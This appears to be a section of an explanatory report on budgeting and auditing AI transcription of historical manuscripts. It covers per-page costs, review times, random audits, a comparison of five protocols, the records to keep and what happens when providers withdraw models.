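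Very large collections can still be expensive to process. Ferrara estimates that sending 20 million newspaper pages to a leading model would cost about $600,000, also three cents a page. Ferrara advises projecting the bill from a small test, and notes that batch processing typically halves the price, though results may take up to a day.

Whole-project budgets show the cost more fully. The University of Georgia's project on enslaved people had a grant of $137,000 for more than 20,000 pages, according to Transkribus. That is just under $7 a page, although the grant also covered identifying the people named in the documents. *Transcription cost methodology*, which compares projects that transcribe weather records, adds up the cost of staff time and contracts and divides the total by the number of observations produced. An overseer could calculate the cost per letter or database record in the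 same way, and should include the cost of the audit.

Transcription by volunteers still costs money. Transcribe Bentham asks the public to transcribe the manuscripts of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, and staff check each transcript before approving it. *Making such bargain* (Causer, Grint and colleagues, 2018) reports that the project's first grant paid for a transcription platform, the digitisation of about 15,000 pages and two full-time researchers. Volunteers produced 1.18 million words in about 20 months, and at that pace two million words would take nearly three years.

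### A worked example with 10,000 pages

A collection of 10,000 pages with 200 words on each contains two million words. If the handwriting were like that of Humphries's fifty test pages, Gemini alone would get about 27,600 words wrong at the rates he reported on Generative History. Comparing its transcription with those of two other models would flag about 74,000 places and expose about 21,000 of those errors. The other 6,600, including perhaps 600 wrong dates and numbers, would remain because all three models had made the same mistake.

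These counts leave out differences in capitals and punctuation. On the strict score, which includes them, about 70,000 words would still differ from the manuscript after review.

At five seconds per flag, or 720 decisions an hour, a reviewer would need 103 hours to settle the 74,000 flags. Humphries says a check takes "only a few seconds" but gives no timings, so an overseer should test the five-second figure before budgeting with it.

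Difficult words could take up most of the time. Perhaps nine flags in ten take five seconds, while the tenth takes two minutes because the reviewer has to compare letter shapes elsewhere on the page. The average is then

$$0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 120 = 16.5 \text{ seconds}$$

and the total is about 340 hours, with nearly 250 of them spent on the difficult tenth. Zhang's co-authors needed about a minute a line to check medieval court records. If every flag took that long, the review would last about 1,240 hours.

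A timed pilot on a few hundred flags from many pages would settle the question cheaply, and it should measure accuracy as well as speed. Brumfield describes a project called Written Rummage that inserted extra words into transcriptions of 19th-century diaries before sending them to proofreaders. If a proofreader removed the insertions, the software treated the other errors as corrected too. Extra words are easy to notice, so the overseer could instead plant plausible wrong words among the flags and count how many the reviewer accepts at five seconds each.

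The number of flags also depends on the handwriting. If the models disagreed on 20% of words, the reviewer would have to check 400,000 flags, which would take more than 1,800 hours at 16.5 seconds each. Retyping the worst pages might then make more sense.

### Adding a random audit and a check of each claim

The next step is a random audit of the corrected text. Two people could each transcribe the same 300 lines, one picked at random from each of 300 random pages, without seeing the machine's version. At two minutes a line, this takes 20 hours of work in total and covers about 3,000 words. If the corrected text is as good as Humphries's, the auditors should find about ten errors. That would imply a total of roughly 3,000 to 12,000 wrong words, or a wider range if the errors cluster on a few pages. The estimate is rough, but precise enough to detect an error rate five times higher than expected.

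The audit measures errors across the whole text without correcting most of them, so any passage that supports a published claim needs its own check. After the review, about one word in 300 is still wrong. If errors are independent, the chance that a 30-word passage contains at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0033)^{30} \approx 9\%$$

With Gemini's uncorrected text, the chance would be about 34%. Many of these errors would be modernised spellings that wouldn't change a claim's meaning but would still make a printed quotation wrong.

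If a book or report relied on 400 such passages, about 38 would contain an error. Two people could each read the 400 images, including any heading or date that the claim depends on. At five minutes per passage, this would add about 67 hours, bringing the whole audit to 190 hours if each flag takes five seconds on average, or about 430 if each takes 16.5. At €30 an hour, the work would cost between €5,700 and €12,900, plus up to about €900 for three machine readings at the directory's rate.

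If the historians choose their claims first, reviewers can begin with the letters relevant to those claims and stop when the budget runs out. The random audit should still draw its sample from the whole collection.

### Five protocols compared

The table uses the same 10,000 pages and €30 an hour. Its error figures assume that the pages are as legible as Humphries's.

| Protocol | Human work | Errors likely to remain | Cost | Suitable uses |
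|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, unchecked | Setting up the run | About 27,600 wrong words, but nobody would know if there were far more | About €10 to €300 in charges | Finding pages that a person will then read |
| One model with a random audit | About 20 hours | Still about 27,600, with a measured error rate | About €600 plus charges | Search, and statistics corrected with the sample |
| Several models with human adjudication | 103 to 340 hours | About 6,600 wrong words, or more if the reviewer makes mistakes | €3,100 to €10,200 plus charges | Databases and reading copies |
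| Human double-keying | Two typists for every page, and an adjudicator | About 1,100 wrong characters at the rate for German printed books, and probably more for handwriting | €147,000 at the directory's price | Scripts that models read badly, and data that many people will reuse |
| Full editorial proofreading | About 2,500 to 3,500 working days | Unmeasured, but probably mostly plausible wrong words | About €600,000 to €840,000 | Editions that others will quote |

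The last row is the roughest estimate. It assumes that a student types five to seven pages a day, as Humphries's team found, and that each of three later checks takes a quarter as long as the typing, as Zhang's team found with court records. The double-keying row uses a company's price for a printed source, so the gap between those two rows is weak evidence of which method is more efficient.

A project can also mix protocols. It could double-key the court rolls, compare models on the letters and fully proofread the forty letters it plans to publish. Each page's record should then show which protocol the project used, because a reader can't tell from the typed text.

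### How many errors are too many?

Whether a word is worth checking depends on how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm the error would do. If $p$ is the probability of an error, $L$ is the loss it would cause and $c$ is the cost of a check that would catch it, the check is worthwhile when

$$p \times L > c$$

At €30 an hour, a five-second check of one word costs about four cents. A flagged word in Humphries's test had a 28% chance of being wrong, so checking it pays off if an error would cost more than about 15 cents. A word on which all the models agreed had a 0.34% chance of being wrong, so checking it pays off only if an error would cost more than about €12. The cost of a wrong word in a letter is hard to estimate, but it depends on how the text will be used, so the same text can be good enough for one purpose and not for another.

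**Search** tolerates the most transcription errors, because a person opens the pages it finds. The transcription described in *A machine-readable catalogue of the Tsiolkovsky papers* has many misreadings, but it was good enough to reveal that two files of about 29,000 words each, catalogued under different titles, share two thirds of their text.

**Statistics** can also be useful despite errors, provided the overseer measures the errors for the field and groups involved. For 1921, the Gemini workflow for the medical directory recovered 96% of the birth years the typists had transcribed but only 80% of the counties. A historian could reasonably use that output to study doctors' ages, but a map of doctors by county would need much more checking.

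A quotation has to match the source word for word, and the only way to be sure it does is to check that passage. Humphries, an AI enthusiast, considers automated transcriptions "good enough" for most purposes but treats critical editions as separate work, for which AI provides a starting point at most. The director of the Taylor and Fillmore project at American University, who is more sceptical, likewise says that editors should aim for a text more dependable than the one readers can get from a chatbot at home.

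**Legal evidence** may depend on a single name or fraction, so an average error rate is of little use. In the Bangladeshi land records collected for KhatianDoc, a misread symbol would change how much of a plot someone appears to own. A lawyer can use the transcription to find the right record. Someone qualified to read the script should then check every relevant word against the image, or preferably the original, and take responsibility for the reading. Courts differ in what they accept, so the overseer should ask about the court's requirements before the work starts.

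### Records an auditor needs

An auditor working a year later can check only what the project saved. Ferrara's checklist for economic historians includes the exact model identifier, the dates of use, the settings, the full prompts, the code, the hand-checked data and the raw output. Ferrara calls the raw output the most important item because rerunning the prompt may not reproduce it.

One reason is that companies' servers process requests from many users together, and the mix of requests can change the order in which a server adds up long series of numbers. This can alter the last decimal places of a result, which is sometimes enough to change which word the model produces. The rest of the transcription may then differ too.

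For archival work, the list could look like this:

| Record | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|
| Model identifier, settings and date for each page | Find every page that a faulty version read |
| Full prompt, including any examples | See whether the instructions allowed modern spelling or guesses |
| The exact image file, with any cropping | Tell a misreading from a bad image |
| Raw output, before any cleaning | Find out whether the model or a later step made an error |
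| Each correction, with its author and date | Recheck the work of a careless reviewer |
| The audit sample and the blind transcriptions | Recalculate the error rate |

The list should include the images because two readers may have seen different ones, as with the typists and the machines that read the medical directory.

Ferrara's final test is whether someone without access to the AI company could reproduce every number from the saved files. Dahl and colleagues' public release only partly passes. It includes the extracted data but not the manual transcription, so outsiders can't fully recalculate how often the machines and the typists agreed.

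### When a company withdraws the model

Dahl and colleagues finished reading the 1921 directory with gemini-2.0-flash in early February 2026. Google announced on February 18 that it would shut the model down, and did so on June 1 (Google, 2026). The researchers could still compare the workflows afterward because they had kept the output.

Models can disappear faster than that. Google released Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the baseline in Humphries's test, on November 18, 2025, and shut it down on March 9, 2026, with eleven days' notice. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, the second model in the test, in May and deprecated it in October. An overseer repeating the comparison today could no longer use two of its three models.

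In both cases Google kept the old name working but redirected it. Requests for Gemini 3 Pro Preview went to version 3.1, and requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash now go to version 3.6. A program halfway through a collection could therefore switch models without an error message, and the error rate from the first half might not apply to the second. Because the requested name stays the same, the project should also log the version that the service reports in its reply, if it reports one, and read Google's list of changes before each batch.

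Providers can also phase out settings. Ferrara's guide, published in June 2026, recommends setting the temperature to zero where a service allows it. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. Google deprecated the temperature setting in July.

To prepare for a model's withdrawal, a project can keep private test pages, as Humphries's team does, and run any replacement model on them before using it to read the rest of the collection. Ferrara notes that open-weight models avoid this problem because a project can download and store them, but that they often lag behind the best commercial models.

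### What institutions ask for

*The University of Virginia Archival AI Protocol* (Lo, 2026) mainly covers who controls archival material once an AI system has it. By default, it blocks the use of collections to train general-purpose models, because nobody can reliably remove the material afterwards. An appendix sets minimum standards for citations and logs, which are useful to an auditor.

Each factual statement about an item needs a citation that gives the collection, the item, the place within it where available, the holding organisation and a link. The cited item must directly support the statement. If a transcription is uncertain, the output has to mark it as uncertain and avoid a definite claim. A system that can't supply the citation should decline to answer or give only the parts it can cite. The logs should record, where feasible, the date, the system's version, the query, the items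 retrieved and the output. The appendix also recommends periodically reviewing "a small sample of interactions" but doesn't give a sample size or an acceptable error rate, so an archive that adopts the standard has to choose both.

The companion document, *UVA Archival AI Protocol Implementation Toolkit* (Lo, 2026), sets rules according to how well an archive has described its holdings. AI answers can be public only if the archive has records for individual items. Where an archive has only box and folder lists, staff and approved researchers can use AI output, but the output can't be made public until someone has established item-level references. For material with almost no description, an archivist has to review the output before release. Human review of all output before publication is otherwise optional, so a fully described collection could meet the standard without anyone comparing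 its transcriptions with the pages.

The University of Virginia Library's special collections department goes further in principle, saying in *Archives and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that AI must supplement archivists' judgement and never replace it. The library's *Statement of Shared Practice and UVA Archival AI Protocol* turns the protocol into six voluntary commitments that other institutions can endorse.

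The rules on control may also limit which audit an archive can carry out. Comparing models from different companies means sending every image to each company. Under Lo's toolkit, reviewers who are unsure about a request should treat it as training if the tool sends material to a server the institution doesn't control. The archive would then decline by default, unless it could secure proper attribution and an enforceable right to stop further use. A contract that forbids retention and training may help, but Ferrara warns that a promise to delete data doesn't settle whether the archive was allowed to disclose it. If disclosure isn't allowed, the archive has to compare models on its own machines. It should repeat the timed pilot with those models, because less accurate ones would probably raise more flags and could make the review much longer.
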